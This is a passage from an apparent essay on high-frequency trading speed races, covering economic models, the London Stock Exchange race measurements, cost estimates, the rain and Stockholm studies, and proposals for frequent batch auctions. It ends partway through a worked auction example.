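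Each institution in the model has its own reason to buy or sell, such as tax or the need to offset another risk, which makes that trade worth an extra δ to it. The share will be worth either ε more or ε less than its average value. Fast institutions learn which before they trade and always find a trading partner, while slow ones don't learn it and find a partner only with probability ρ. The firms on the other side can't tell who is informed, so they set a price that allows for the chance that a buyer has good news. Everyone therefore pays more to buy when there are more fast institutions.

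Suppose δ is 8, ε is 10 and ρ is 0.9. The formulas in the paper then give these average gains per institution, before any cost of speed:

| Share of institutions that are fast | Gain if fast | Gain if slow | Advantage of being fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 7.2 | 2.8 |
| 25% | 8 | 5.4 | 2.6 |
| 60% | 6.7 | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| 80% | 5.6 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| 100% | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Each institution gains 7.2 if everyone is slow but only 4 if everyone is fast. Yet at every level in the table it is better to be fast than slow, and Biais and colleagues compare this to the prisoner's dilemma. Even when speed is free, institutions lose because some trades no longer happen. When everyone is fast, an institution that needs to buy but has bad news stays out of the market, because the price is as high as if every buyer had good news. In the Budish model, by contrast, every investor still trades, and the firms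 lose only what they spend.

In the Budish model, each new fast firm makes speed less attractive to the next, because they all share the same prize. A seventh firm in the example would lose money, so it stays out. Here, by contrast, the last column of the table shows that the advantage of being fast grows over part of the range, because slow institutions lose more than fast ones do as speed spreads.

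Suppose speed costs 3.3 and all the institutions are the same size. If nobody else is fast, the advantage of being fast is 2.8, which doesn't cover the cost, so everyone stays slow. If 60% are already fast, the advantage is 3.6 and the rest have reason to follow. Once all of them are fast, each institution keeps 0.7 after paying for speed, compared with 7.2 if all had stayed slow. Either situation can last, and which one the market ends up in depends on what institutions expect the others to do.

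*Equilibrium Fast Trading* (2013), by the same economists, describes the result as an investment wave, in which institutions buy speed just to keep up with the others. This happens only for some parameter values, and for others each purchase discourages the next, as in the Budish model.

The institutions in the model also differ in size. Anyone may buy the equipment, and it costs the same for all, but a large bank can use it in many markets and a small fund in only a few. Large institutions therefore become fast while small ones stay slow, and if enough institutions become fast, the small ones stop trading altogether.

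Speed helps institutions find trades, so the best amount in this model is often above zero, though below what they choose for themselves. A complete ban does worse than having one kind of market that admits fast traders and another that doesn't. Biais and colleagues find that a single market with a tax on investment in speed does best. In the Budish model, a tax would work like the exchange's fee. Fewer firms would buy speed and the prize would stay the same, but part of it would go to the government.

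In *High-Frequency Trading and Market Stability*, Bongaerts and Van Achter (2013) compare high-frequency traders, who can both trade quickly and process information, with traders who have only one of these abilities. They conclude that traders with speed alone adopt it only when it is efficient for society as a whole. Information processing alone causes mild losses, because others become wary of trading with someone who may know more than they do.

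A sniper needs both speed and information, even if the information is only that a price in Chicago has just gone up. The finding about speed alone therefore doesn't contradict the prisoner's dilemma in the Budish model, where firms buy speed to act on news before a rival can.

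## How much money the races capture

In the Budish model, trading firms together spend as much on speed as they can win with it, so the prize determines the size of the arms race. Economists have estimated the prize in two ways. Some looked for price gaps in market data and calculated what each was worth. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill identified the races directly in London Stock Exchange records.

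### One price gap, 2005 to 2011

Budish and his co-authors measured the price gap between the S&P 500 future in Chicago and the fund that tracks the same index. Using price records from 2005 to 2011, timed to the millisecond, they looked for moments when a trader could have profited by buying the cheaper one and selling the more expensive one. They calculated how long each opportunity lasted and how much the trade would have earned.

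As traders got faster, the median duration of an opportunity fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the median profit stayed at about 0.08 index points per unit traded. One share of the fund follows a tenth of the index, so this is 0.8 cents a share, or $8 on 1,000 shares. The steady profit fits the model, in which the prize doesn't depend on speed. The total available profit averaged about $75 million a year and was higher when prices were more volatile.

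These price records cannot show how many firms competed for each opportunity or who got the money. It is also unclear how to estimate the total for the whole market from one pair of securities. A jump in the S&P 500 future can make quotes stale in many other funds and futures, in the United States and abroad, and nobody had measured the opportunities this creates.

Other early estimates had similar limitations. One put the possible profits from outdated prices in British dark pools, which are trading venues that don't display their orders, at about £4.2 million a year. Other researchers counted the moments when the same share had different prices on different US exchanges. Aquilina and colleagues treat those counts as upper limits, because the researchers could not tell which differences a trader could have exploited.

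### Finding the losers

Failed orders and failed cancellations don't change the order book, so ordinary market data show a race as a single trade, but the exchange keeps a record of the failures. The Financial Conduct Authority used its legal powers to request all the messages for shares in the FTSE 350, an index of the 350 largest British companies, from 17 August to 16 October 2015. The researchers dropped one day with corrupted data, which left 43 trading days. They believed nobody had studied a full set of exchange messages before.

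A race had to include messages about the same quote from at least two users. At least one message had to be an attempt to take the quote, at least one had to succeed, and at least one had to fail. A firm's trading desks could have separate user names, so two desks in the same firm could race each other, which fits MacKenzie's account of rival teams.

The users also had to act at the same time, which Aquilina and colleagues defined as too close together for the second sender to be reacting to the first. The exchange typically took about 150 microseconds to process a message and send out the result, and the fastest traders needed another 29 microseconds to respond. If the second message arrived within about 179 microseconds of the first, its sender had to be responding to something else, most likely the same news.

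The exchange's processing time varied, so each race had its own time limit, which averaged about 200 microseconds. The researchers capped the limit at 500 microseconds because, with more time, the second sender might have seen new prices for another share or on another exchange.

Two unrelated messages can also arrive together by chance, but this is rare. If messages arrived at random, the average FTSE 100 share would have one or two such pairs within 200 microseconds a day. Even if the whole day were as busy as its busiest half-hour, the share would have only about 13 pairs within 500 microseconds, compared with the actual 537 races a day.

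### Nine weeks in London

The average FTSE 100 share had 537 races a day. They lasted 0.043 seconds in total, and about 22% of the day's trading by value took place in that time. The 250 smaller companies averaged 70 races a day each, though about a quarter of these companies had hardly any. The winner's lead was most often 5 to 10 microseconds, but it was more than 46 microseconds in half of the races.

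Within the first 500 microseconds, the average race attracted 3.3 users. They sent nearly eight orders to take the quote for every attempt to cancel it, and takers won about 90% of the races. The six firms that won most often tried to cancel in about 35% of the races where their own quotes were at stake, and everyone else in less than 8%. Aquilina and colleagues suspect that owners have usually heard that someone has taken their quote before they realize it is stale.

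Those six firms won 82% of the races in FTSE 100 shares, and the top three won 54%. They were also the most frequent losers. The top firm won 21% of races and was the first to fail in another 18%. The second won 18% and was the first to fail in 27%. This looks more like the model's group of equally fast firms than a market where one firm is always ahead. At about that time, the head of a US high-frequency firm told one of the researchers that seven firms there were in the "lead lap".

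The concentration doesn't show whether the winners made money overall, because the data don't include what they spent on speed.

To value a race, the researchers compared the price in the race with the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices ten seconds later. They multiplied the difference by the number of shares on offer. The average FTSE 100 race was worth about half a tick per share and £1.95 in total.

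The median race was worth nothing. One race in ten was worth about £8 or more, and one in a hundred at least £45, so a minority of races produced most of the money. Across all 350 companies, the winner would have lost money by this measure in 29% of races, either because other news moved the price within the ten seconds or because the original signal was misleading. Racing was still much safer than high-frequency trading in general. About 70% of the London races that showed any gain or loss after a second showed a gain, while the head of Virtu, a large trading firm, had said that 51 or 52% of its trades were profitable.

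Measuring the value of a win ten seconds after the race affects the result. After one millisecond, the average win in a FTSE 100 share was worth only 40 pence, because the winner had just paid the spread and the price had not finished moving. It was worth £1.72 after one second and £1.82 after 100 seconds. The ten-second figure is the highest for these shares, but only slightly, and for the smaller companies the value was still rising after a minute.

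Using the midpoint also assumes that the winner can resell the shares without paying the spread a second time. Aquilina and colleagues defend this assumption on the grounds that sniping firms often post quotes too, and that races to buy are as common as races to sell.

### What the races cost everyone else

Race profits in the 350 companies averaged £132,378 a day. This includes the money that quote owners saved by cancelling in time. The researchers divide it by the value of the shares traded, which their figures imply was about £3.16 billion a day:

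£132,378 ÷ £3.16 billion = 0.42 basis points

A basis point is a hundredth of one per cent. Liquidity providers have to earn back their losses from the trades that happen outside races, which were about 79% of the total, or £2.48 billion. The cost to those trades is therefore a little higher:

£132,378 ÷ £2.48 billion = 0.53 basis points

Races between other traders cost an investor about £53,400 for every £1 billion of shares the investor trades outside races, or 53 pence for every £10,000.

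The next step compares this with the cost of liquidity, or what traders pay to be able to trade immediately. The usual measure is the effective spread, the distance between the price a trader gets and the midpoint at that moment. In London it averaged just under 3.2 basis points. If sniping stopped, competing liquidity providers would no longer need the part of the spread that covers their losses in races:

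0.53 ÷ 3.2 = about 17%

The 17% is a prediction from the model, since the study doesn't observe a market without sniping. It assumes that providers pass the whole saving on to other traders. It also doesn't account for spreads that are already one tick wide, which can't narrow, although providers might offer more shares at the same price.

Aquilina and colleagues also report that races account for about 33% of the effective spread across all 350 companies. This figure counts the full price move against the owner of the sniped quote. Counting only the sniper's profit gives 17%, which is the estimate of what traders would save if sniping stopped. Rounded figures for the average FTSE 100 share show the difference. A sniper buys at 3 basis points above the midpoint, and the midpoint then rises by 5, so the sniper keeps 2. About 23% of trading in these shares happens in races. If the full 5 points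 count, races make up a little over a third of the effective spread. If only the sniper's 2 points count, and the other 77% of trading has to pay for them, the cost is 0.6 basis points, or 20% of the spread.

Liquidity providers' results fit this account. Ten seconds after a trade, they had lost an average of 1.83 basis points if the trade was part of a race and gained 0.24 if it was not. When someone took their quotes in a race, the six leading firms lost 1.70 basis points, nearly as much as the 1.93 lost by other firms. Their speed helped them cancel quotes more often, but it did little to reduce their losses when someone else won the race.

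### From London to $5 billion a year

At £132,378 a day, race profits on the London Stock Exchange would total about £33 million over 250 trading days. British shares also trade elsewhere, and race profits closely track trading volume, so the researchers applied London's ratio of race profits to volume to the whole UK market and got about £60 million a year.

They then applied 0.42 basis points to the share trading that exchanges worldwide reported for 2018, which their figures imply was about $114 trillion. This gave $4.8 billion. Allowing for how much prices moved in each market lowered the estimate to $4.7 billion. For 2020, when the pandemic made markets unusually busy, the two methods gave $6.5 billion and $7.0 billion.

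Most of the worldwide total comes from places where the study had no data on races. The three largest US exchange groups account for about 59% of it, while the London exchange's own group, which then included the Milan exchange, accounts for about 2%. Aquilina and colleagues assume that a dollar of trading in New York produces as much race profit as a dollar in London. US trading is spread over more venues, which could mean more stale quotes, but they did not adjust for such differences.

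The volume figures omit dark pools, where sniping also happens, and for some exchanges they include the opening and closing auctions, which should be left out. The estimate covers only shares and exchange-traded funds, so any profits from races in futures, government bonds, currencies and options would be extra.

As a check, the researchers started instead from worldwide spreads published by Virtu and got about $6 billion. But this calculation uses the 17% from London, so it doesn't test whether other markets are like London.

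Adding the earlier $75 million a year to the $5 billion could count some of the same money twice, because one side of that trade is a fund that trades on US stock exchanges. The $75 million is a little under 3% of the US part of the estimate, although the two figures come from different years and methods.

### How much the definition matters

The researchers repeated the whole analysis with other definitions of a race. The table shows some of the results. The last three columns cover all 350 companies.

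| Definition of a race | Races a day per FTSE 100 share | Share of trading in races | Cost to all trading, basis points | Implied cut in cost of liquidity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more users within 50 microseconds | 297 | 10% | 0.20 | 7% |
| 2 or more within 100 microseconds | 389 | 13% | 0.26 | 9% |
| 3 or more within the main study's limit | 229 | 12% | 0.29 | 10% |
| Main definition: 2 or more, limit about 200 microseconds | 537 | 21% | 0.42 | 17% |
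| 2 or more within 500 microseconds | 720 | 35% | 0.60 | 28% |
| 2 or more within 1 millisecond | 768 | 40% | 0.68 | 35% |
| 2 or more within 3 milliseconds | 800 | 44% | 0.74 | 42% |

A longer time limit increases the number of races counted but hardly changes the profit per share in each race. The lowest and highest costs in the table correspond to worldwide totals of $2.3 billion and $8.4 billion for 2018. Statistical error is much smaller than this range, so most of the uncertainty comes from deciding what counts as a race. Aquilina and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of definitions is somewhat subjective. A strict enough rule, such as requiring five users within 50 microseconds, would bring the total close to zero.

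A limit somewhere in the middle has advantages. A 50-microsecond limit leaves out firms that were plainly competing but had slightly slower equipment. A 3-millisecond limit gives the second sender time to see the first trade and react to it, so the method may count some events that aren't races. Whatever the limit, the method misses firms that saw they were too late and sent nothing.

Some of the races may not have been over stale quotes either. In a model by Li, Wang and Ye, an investor's trading program sometimes posts such a generous offer that fast firms race to take it, even without news. About 12% of the London races followed the kind of price change that such an offer would produce. The data also don't identify the signal behind each of the other races, so they can't settle Kuhle's disagreement with Budish about whether price jumps start outside the market or come from investors who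 split their orders.

### A myth or a rigged market

In 2014 the writer Michael Lewis claimed in his book *Flash Boys* that the market was rigged. In 2016 Bill Harts, head of the Modern Markets Initiative, a lobby group for high-frequency traders, said, "Widespread latency arbitrage is a myth." Both claims predate the London study.

Aquilina and colleagues see some truth in both views. The cost is too small for ordinary households to worry about when saving for retirement, but races account for a fifth of trading in the shares of large British companies, which makes them hard to call a myth. The largest flow in the races, 34% of the volume, went from firms outside the leading six to four firms that mostly sniped, a pattern the researchers thought looked more like rigging than a myth.

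### Newer measurements

Both main datasets are more than ten years old. The prices for the future and the fund end in 2011, and the London messages end in October 2015. Faster equipment since then may not matter much if the model is right that speed doesn't change the size of the prize, but exchanges and their customers may have changed in other ways. The estimates for 2020 apply the 2015 rate to newer trading volumes, so they don't show whether the rate has changed.

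More recent US figures count opportunities rather than money. Ibikunle, Moews and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading*, examined public quotes for 120 US shares from 2010 to 2023. They counted an opportunity whenever the midpoint jumped to more than a cent above the previous best selling price, or more than a cent below the previous best buying price. They found an average of 68 a day per share and a maximum of 1,211.

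The US average is much lower than London's figure of 537 races, but comparing the two would be misleading. The US method leaves out any jump that would earn a sniper a cent or less per share, while many London races were for less than a tick. Public quotes also don't show whether anyone tried to take an opportunity.

Ibikunle and colleagues found that on days when opportunities in a share were one standard deviation higher, fast firms took other traders' quotes 1.0% more and posted their own 1.6% less. They also found that spreads were wider in shares where fast firms took more quotes and narrower in shares where they posted more.

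These findings fit the idea that sniping makes it costlier to post quotes, but the evidence is indirect. The researchers could not see who made each trade, so they estimated fast firms' activity with a machine-learning model trained on data from 2009. They also caution against treating the spread results as precise measures of cause and effect.

Maciejewski studied more than a year of data on a Nasdaq index futures contract traded in Chicago. The exchange's matching engine often processed consecutive transactions less than a microsecond apart. He leaves open why orders arrive so close together, and he doesn't measure anyone's profit.

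Anyone who repeated the London study elsewhere would need a new time limit, because the study's 200-microsecond limit depended on how quickly the London exchange and its customers responded in 2015. They would also need the failed messages. In 2021, when Aquilina and colleagues published their results, they believed that most regulators did not collect these messages and that exchanges kept them inconsistently.

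## Whether the spending destroys value

In the Budish model, firms race without making a profit. Critics of the race go further and argue that it makes society as a whole poorer. Their argument has three premises: firms spend the whole prize on speed, the last gain in speed benefits only the firm that wins with it, and investors bear the cost because sniping widens the spread.

The argument needs all three. Firms in many competitive industries spend nearly everything they earn, but this isn't considered wasteful because customers want what the money buys. If speed were useless but cheap, trading firms would keep most of the prize as profit. That would transfer money from investors to the firms' owners but waste few resources.

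Critics sometimes add that the race doesn't change any outcomes. In the Budish model, it changes some of them:

| Outcome | All firms become equally faster | One firm pulls ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Prize | Same | Same |
| Spread | Same | Same |
| Who wins the races | Each firm as often as before | The leader |
| When prices adjust to news | Sooner | Sooner |

Which firm wins the race matters mainly to the firms, but everyone who trades uses the price. Gaps between Chicago and New Jersey prices typically closed 90 milliseconds sooner in 2011 than in 2005, so the second premise depends on whether anyone could use those 90 milliseconds.

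### How much of the prize becomes spending

In the Budish model, firms spend the whole prize competing for it. Nobody knows how much of it they spend in real markets, because firms keep their investment in speed private, as Capponi and Zhu (2025) point out in *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races*. Researchers can't see what a firm pays its engineers, for example, although they can look up who holds a radio licence.

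Some of the costs are known. The links between Chicago and New Jersey cost more than $500 million, including five years of running costs. *Liquid speed* (Brolley and Zoican, 2019) cites an estimate by Budish, Lee and Shim that exchanges' co-location fees came to between $874 million and $1,024 million in 2018. If the rate of race profits was the same in the United States as in London, race profits at the three largest US exchange groups were about $2.8 billion that year, and the fees equaled about a third of that. But firms also pay for co-location for reasons other than racing.

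A fee also isn't entirely a use of resources, because the exchange spends only part of it on buildings and computers and keeps the rest. Brolley and Zoican think some of this equipment is wasteful too, since exchanges buy it to handle the bursts of messages that races produce. The New York Stock Exchange could process 17,000 messages a second at the start of 2007 and 250,000 in 2011. US exchanges together handle about 3.2 million messages a second on an ordinary day and 25.2 million during bursts. Brolley and Zoican estimate that as much as 90% of this high-capacity equipment sits idle for 90% of the trading day. Even without races, exchanges would need some spare capacity for crises, when many people trade at once.

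Firms with cheaper technology keep part of the prize as profit. In the earlier example, the prize was 9 ticks a minute and six firms each paid 1.5 for speed. Suppose one of them finds a route with fewer towers and pays only 0.5. It still wins 1.5 ticks a minute, so it makes a profit of 1, and total spending falls from 9 ticks to 8. Real costs differed by more than this, since some microwave routes needed four times as many hops as others.

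The tick that the cheaper firm keeps is a transfer from investors to the firm's owners, so society as a whole has as much as before. Investors may reasonably think this unfair, but it is not waste. The social loss is what the engineers, radios and electricity would have produced elsewhere. If a trading firm pays $500,000 to an engineer whose work would have been worth $300,000 in another industry, society loses $300,000 and the other $200,000 is a transfer to the engineer.

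For a few years, firms can also spend more than the whole prize is worth, because they pay before they know who will win. Some firms that owned microwave links and dropped out of the race may never have earned their money back.

Capponi and Zhu study trading on blockchains, which are transaction records that many computers maintain together. On the networks they examine, messages take unpredictable paths, so a slightly faster link helps little. Traders instead send many copies of the same order and pay a fee for each copy that fails. The failures are public, so anyone can count this part of the traders' effort. But the fees usually go to whoever runs the network, so some of the apparent waste is again a transfer.

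### Knowing something early

In *The Private and Social Value of Information*, Hirshleifer (1971) explained why people may pay a great deal for information that is worthless to society. He distinguished foreknowledge from discovery. Foreknowledge is knowing early what everyone will learn later, such as tomorrow's weather, and it helps its owner only because they have it before others do. Discovery is finding out something that would otherwise stay unknown, such as the properties of a material.

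In his main example, each person has 100 units of corn now and will have 200 next year if conditions are good, or 80 if they are bad. Everyone puts the chance of a good year at 60%. People can trade claims to next year's corn that pay out only in a good year, or only in a bad one. A claim to one unit of good-year corn costs 0.3 units of today's corn, and a claim to one unit of bad-year corn costs 0.5.

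Suppose one woman secretly learns that the year will be good. Her 80 units of bad-year corn are now worthless, but nobody else knows it. She sells them for 80 × 0.5 = 40 units of today's corn and uses those to buy 40 ÷ 0.3 = 133 units of good-year corn. If everyone had learned the news together, nobody would have bought her bad-year corn. The price of good-year corn would have risen to 0.5, and everyone would have kept what they had.

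| Who learns next year's conditions | Her corn in a good year | Her corn in a bad year |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 200 | 80 |
| Only she does | 333 | 200 |
| Everyone | 200 | 80 |

Her knowledge doesn't make any more corn grow, so the extra 133 units come from the people who traded with her. She would pay a lot for the news, but the community as a whole should pay nothing for it. Hirshleifer compared spending on such news to mining gold for use as money, since a larger quantity of money only raises prices.

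The result changes if people can do something useful with the news. In a second version, each person can invest one unit of corn now and get 2.5 more next year, but must choose in advance whether the extra corn will come in a good year or a bad one. At the original prices, the bad-year investment is worth 1.25 units of today's corn and the good-year one only 0.75, so everyone chooses the bad-year investment. If the news of a good year becomes public, everyone switches and has 2.5 more units to eat, which is a real gain. A person who learns the news in secret doesn't switch, because she can still sell her bad-year corn to others at the old price. She gains about 137 units this way, 55 times what each person gains from public news, but produces no useful corn.

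The price in Chicago is foreknowledge, since it will reach New Jersey within milliseconds. Much of what ordinary financial research finds is also foreknowledge. An analyst who studies shipping records, for example, estimates sales that the company will eventually publish. The analyst and the sniper differ in how much time they give other people to act. If the share price falls two months early, a lender may refuse the company a loan, or a supplier may make fewer parts. Four milliseconds is too short for either decision and leaves time only for other computers to trade.

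Hirshleifer assumed perfect markets in which trading costs nothing, but he allowed that information might benefit everyone if it improved an imperfect process of exchange. A defender of the race can therefore accept his argument and still claim that speed makes trading cheaper. That claim is empirical, and it is difficult to test because firms choose when to buy speed, often while other things in the market are changing.

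### What happens when it rains

Shkilko and Sokolov (2016), in *Every cloud has a silver lining*, used the weather to get around this difficulty. In 2011 and 2012, only a small group of firms could use the microwave links from Chicago. Heavy rain or snow disrupts the signal, so those firms have to stop trading or fall back on the cable, which is 1.5 to 2.5 milliseconds slower each way by the travel times that Laughlin and his co-authors measured. Bad weather therefore temporarily removes the fastest firms' lead for reasons unrelated to the market.

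The researchers added together measurements taken every 15 minutes at 83 weather stations along the route, because a narrow band of rain over Indiana can break the whole chain. Under the strictest of their several definitions, disruptions covered about 10% of all intervals and lasted 49 minutes on average. The researchers then compared trading in the 100 most active US exchange-traded funds in wet and dry intervals, adjusting for market volatility.

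The main measure was price impact, which is how far the midpoint between the best prices moves in the direction of a trade over the next 15 seconds. When price impact is high, liquidity providers often sell just before the price rises or buy just before it falls. In heavy rain, price impact was about 7% lower. The effective spread was lower by 0.043 standard deviations, and volatility was lower by 0.118 standard deviations. There were also fewer trades, probably because snipers had fewer stale quotes to take.

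Bad weather might also affect traders' moods, so Shkilko and Sokolov repeated the analysis using only rain in Ohio, which all the microwave routes cross but where few financial firms have offices. The results held. Rain had no effect on the cost of trading futures in Chicago, which makes sense because price news travels mostly from Chicago to New Jersey.

A change in the microwave business provided a second test. In the winter of 2012–13, one company started selling Chicago prices over its network to anyone for a modest subscription, and others soon copied it. After that, rain had no detectable effect on the funds, presumably because it no longer removed anyone's lead. Price impact, the effective spread and volatility were also lower in February to April 2013 than in September to November 2012, while trading volume was higher. In the published version of the study, Shkilko and Sokolov (2020)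 add that the lasting change increased the gains from trade.

Trading became cheaper both when rain slowed the fastest firms and when the subscriptions sped up everyone else, so the cost seems to have come from the difference in speed rather than from speed itself. Harts, the industry lobbyist who called latency arbitrage a myth, drew the favourable lesson that the market got somewhat worse when a few firms had microwaves and recovered when everyone did. The study supports the claim of a recovery, but it has no direct measurement of the market before microwaves because its data begin in January 2011, after the first network opened.

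Equal access didn't stop the spending. In 2020 firms were still running rival networks on the route and competing for leads of less than a microsecond. When a service makes every firm equally fast, each firm has a reason to look for the next small advantage.

The rain results also don't fit the simple Budish model well. In that model, the spread depends only on the price jumps and the number of investors, so it should be the same in any weather. One possible explanation is that providers in the model also charge investors for the sniping profits they give up by posting quotes. Real providers may charge mainly for their losses, which are smaller when they can update their quotes in time. The claim that speed leaves the spread unchanged seems to understate the harm the race does when a few firms have a lead that others can't buy.

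### Who pays the snipers

The London estimate of a 17% cut in the cost of liquidity depends on providers passing on what they would save if sniping stopped. The rain study gives some evidence that they would, because the effective spread fell during episodes lasting less than an hour.

Shkilko and Sokolov found that the realized spread, which is what a provider has left after the price has moved, also fell, so providers passed on more than they saved. Providers who normally stay back may have posted better offers while the danger was lower, or the microwave firms may have switched from taking quotes to posting them. The data don't identify the traders, so the researchers couldn't tell which explanation was right.

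Investors saved less in funds whose spread was already close to one cent. Rain reduced price impact more in these funds than in others, but the effective spread narrowed less because it had little room to fall. Liquidity providers there may have kept some of the benefit or offered more shares at the same price.

A wider spread is mostly another transfer, from investors to providers and then to snipers and their equipment suppliers. It also causes a loss if it deters people from trading. An investor who would gain half a cent a share from a trade won't make it if the spread costs a full cent. The Budish model omits this loss, but the model by Biais and colleagues includes a similar one. The higher volume after the microwave subscriptions began suggests that this loss occurs in practice.

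### A faster connection in Stockholm

Evidence from Stockholm suggests that spending on speed does not always destroy value. In September 2012, Nasdaq's exchange there offered its co-location customers an even faster connection for an extra fee, and market makers bought it. Brogaard, Hagströmer and colleagues (2015), in *Trading Fast and Slow*, found that trading became cheaper, even for traders who had no computers at the exchange.

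The effective spread fell by 2%, which cut the cost of a 500,000 Swedish kronor trade from 420 kronor to 412. The average order size the market could absorb before the price moved also rose, from 761,000 kronor to 822,000. Brogaard and colleagues had the exchange's list of subscribers, which showed that it was mainly market makers who bought the upgrade.

Less sniping explains part of the improvement, but most of it came from a change in how market makers manage their inventory, the stock of shares they hold. A market maker that has bought too many shares faces a loss if the price falls, so it usually lowers the price at which it offers to buy more, which gives sellers a worse deal. After the upgrade, the fastest firms kept posting competitive prices to both buyers and sellers even when they held a large inventory, probably because they could now change their quotes or sell shares quickly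 if the price fell.

This real benefit applies to firms that use speed to manage their own quotes, whereas the microwave firms in the rain study used it mainly to take quotes from others. The London races look more like the rain study, since takers won most of them.

The amounts are small in both directions. Eight kronor on 500,000 is 0.16 basis points, while the London races cost other traders an estimated 0.53 basis points. The two figures come from different markets and different measures, and one is the effect of a single upgrade, so subtracting one from the other does not give the net cost of speed. The Stockholm result also depends on one date, whereas the rain result draws on many episodes of rain. Some of the buyers' gain also came at the expense of rivals. In a draft of the study, Brogaard and colleagues (2013) reported that firms that upgraded increased their share of the business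 of posting quotes.

Both studies cover the years when firms were saving microseconds and milliseconds. Evidence on smaller savings is scarce, but it is less favourable to speed. Ye, Yao and Gai, cited by Brolley and Zoican, found that fewer shares were on offer in the order book when Nasdaq cut its delays from microseconds to nanoseconds. A model by Menkveld and Zoican could explain this. In the model, when an exchange gets faster, fast firms meet each other more often and slow investors less often. Liquidity providers then face more sniping for each ordinary customer, so they widen their quotes.

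### Computers are older than the race

Defenders of high-frequency trading often point out that spreads have fallen enormously since people did the trading. Aldridge (2026), in the survey *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, describes the early research as largely favourable. Computer trading narrowed spreads and made quotes more informative, and high-frequency firms tended to trade in the direction of lasting price changes and against temporary pricing errors. These firms also worsened the US market crash of May 2010, though they didn't start it.

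These studies mostly compare markets that have more computer trading with markets that have less. Ending the speed race would leave the computers in place, so judging the race would require comparing a market where computers respond in 5 microseconds with one where they respond in 50.

The difference is easiest to see in hedging, one of the best reasons to want speed. A market maker that sells fund shares in New Jersey may buy futures in Chicago, so that a rise in the index doesn't hurt it. Until the second trade goes through, it is exposed, and it widens its spread to cover the risk. Suppose a share costs $600 and typically moves by 1%, or $6, over a trading day of 23,400 seconds. If the price wanders at random, the typical move grows with the square root of time:

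typical move = $6 × √(delay in seconds ÷ 23,400)

| Delay before the hedge | Typical move in cents |
|---|---|
| 213 milliseconds, a person's reaction | 1.81 |
| 6.65 milliseconds, Spread Networks' cable | 0.32 |
| 4 milliseconds, a microwave link | 0.25 |
| 3.999 milliseconds, a link one microsecond faster | 0.25 |

Replacing the person removes about 1.5 cents of exposure, replacing the cable with microwaves removes another 0.07 cents, and saving the last microsecond removes about 0.00003 cents. Real prices also jump, and market makers worry more about jumps than about random drift. But every firm sees a jump in a public signal at practically the same time, so being a microsecond faster mostly determines which firm takes the loss.

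### The best case for speed

The better arguments for the race are about speed relative to other traders. A market maker that can cancel its quotes before snipers reach them faces less risk, so it can offer better prices. Shkilko and Sokolov (2017), in slides for a Bank of Canada workshop, list four theoretical papers in which speed differences can help a market, including Hoffmann's. But in Hoffmann's model, slower market makers suffer more sniping and widen their quotes, so the overall effect depends on how many market makers are fast.

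Another argument is that traders on one side of the market benefit when those on the other side get faster. In *Trading Speed Competition*, Bongaerts, Kong and Van Achter describe a market where some traders only post offers and others only take them, and both pay for the speed at which they watch for opportunities. Suppose, for illustration, that each side independently notices half of the chances to trade. Both sides notice a quarter of them, and those become trades. If those who post offers start to notice 80%, the share rises to 40%. The takers get part of this gain for free, and the firms posting offers don't take that into account when they decide how much speed to buy, so they may buy too little.

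Whether participants in the model spend too much on speed depends on how much a trade is worth when it comes soon after the last one. If every trade brings the same gain regardless of timing, they mostly spend too little. If the gain shrinks as trades come closer together, an arms race is much more likely. Bongaerts and his co-authors consider shrinking gains more realistic, because an investor who adjusted a portfolio a second ago has little reason to adjust it again.

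The argument also works best where buyers and sellers have trouble finding each other. In the London races, the competitors all noticed the opportunity at almost the same time, and extra speed would only have changed who got it.

Earlier price adjustment helps people who would otherwise trade at an outdated price. The rain study allows a rough estimate of how many there are. Its five most active funds averaged about 3.6 trades a second each. If these trades were evenly spaced, one would fall inside about a third of the 97-millisecond gaps of 2005, but only one in forty of the 7-millisecond gaps of 2011. Cutting one more microsecond would protect a trade in about one gap out of 280,000. When someone does trade at an outdated price, the person on the other side gains what they lose.

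Racing may also produce technology that other people can use. Low-delay radios led to a proposal for a faster internet service, and trading firms are early customers for hollow-core fibre. Bongaerts and his co-authors also make this point, citing the internet, which began as a largely military project. They left such benefits out of their model as too unpredictable to estimate. An industry that spent the same money directly on better communications would probably also have made useful discoveries, and might have built one excellent network instead of 17 similar ones.

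### How large the loss could be

The evidence supports the claim that the race wastes resources at the margin. Market makers can use speed well, as in Stockholm, but no study described here finds that investors gain from the last few microseconds. There is also good evidence that investors bear a cost, at least for US funds in the years when only a few firms had microwave links.

The waste can't be assumed to equal the full value of the prize for being fastest. Over the long run, firms won't knowingly spend more than that prize, which for shares worldwide was somewhere between $2.3 billion and $8.4 billion in 2018. The waste in equipment and labour is smaller than the prize, because firms and exchanges keep some of the money as profit and engineers earn more than they would elsewhere. Wider spreads add to the loss because investors give up some trades. Only the firms' own accounts could show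 whether they use up most of the prize or a small part of it, and firms don't publish them in enough detail.

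## Changing the rule that rewards arriving first

A continuous order book handles messages one at a time, so the first trader to reach a stale quote always gets it. Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed replacing it with frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects all orders over a short interval and clears them together at one price. Exchanges have mostly chosen instead to delay some or all incoming orders, and one blockchain now sells a head start to the highest bidder.

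A batch auction removes most of the prize for arriving first, while a sale of priority keeps the prize but moves part of it from the racers to whoever runs the market.

### One batch, step by step

*A Market Design Perspective on the HFT Debate* (Budish, 2016) sets out rules for auctions held at fixed intervals, such as every 10 or 100 milliseconds. During each interval, traders send the same kinds of orders as they do now and can change or withdraw them freely. The exchange keeps this activity secret until the interval ends, so that traders can't exploit it. It then adds up how many shares buyers want and how many sellers offer at each price. If supply and demand meet, all trades take place at the price where they meet. The exchange publishes the orders that don't trade and carries them over to the next auction.

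Suppose that at the end of an interval, sellers are offering 1,000 shares of the fund at $600.01, another 500 at $600.03 and another 500 at $600.06. One buyer wants 800 shares at up to $600.05, a second wants 700 at up to $600.03, and a third wants 500 at up to $600.00.

| Price | Shares buyers want | Shares sellers offer |
|---|---|---|
| $600.00 | 2,000 | 0 |
| $600.01 | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| $600.02 | 1,500 | 1,000 |
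| $600.03 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| $600.04 | 800 | 1,500 |
| $600.05 | 800 | 1,500 |

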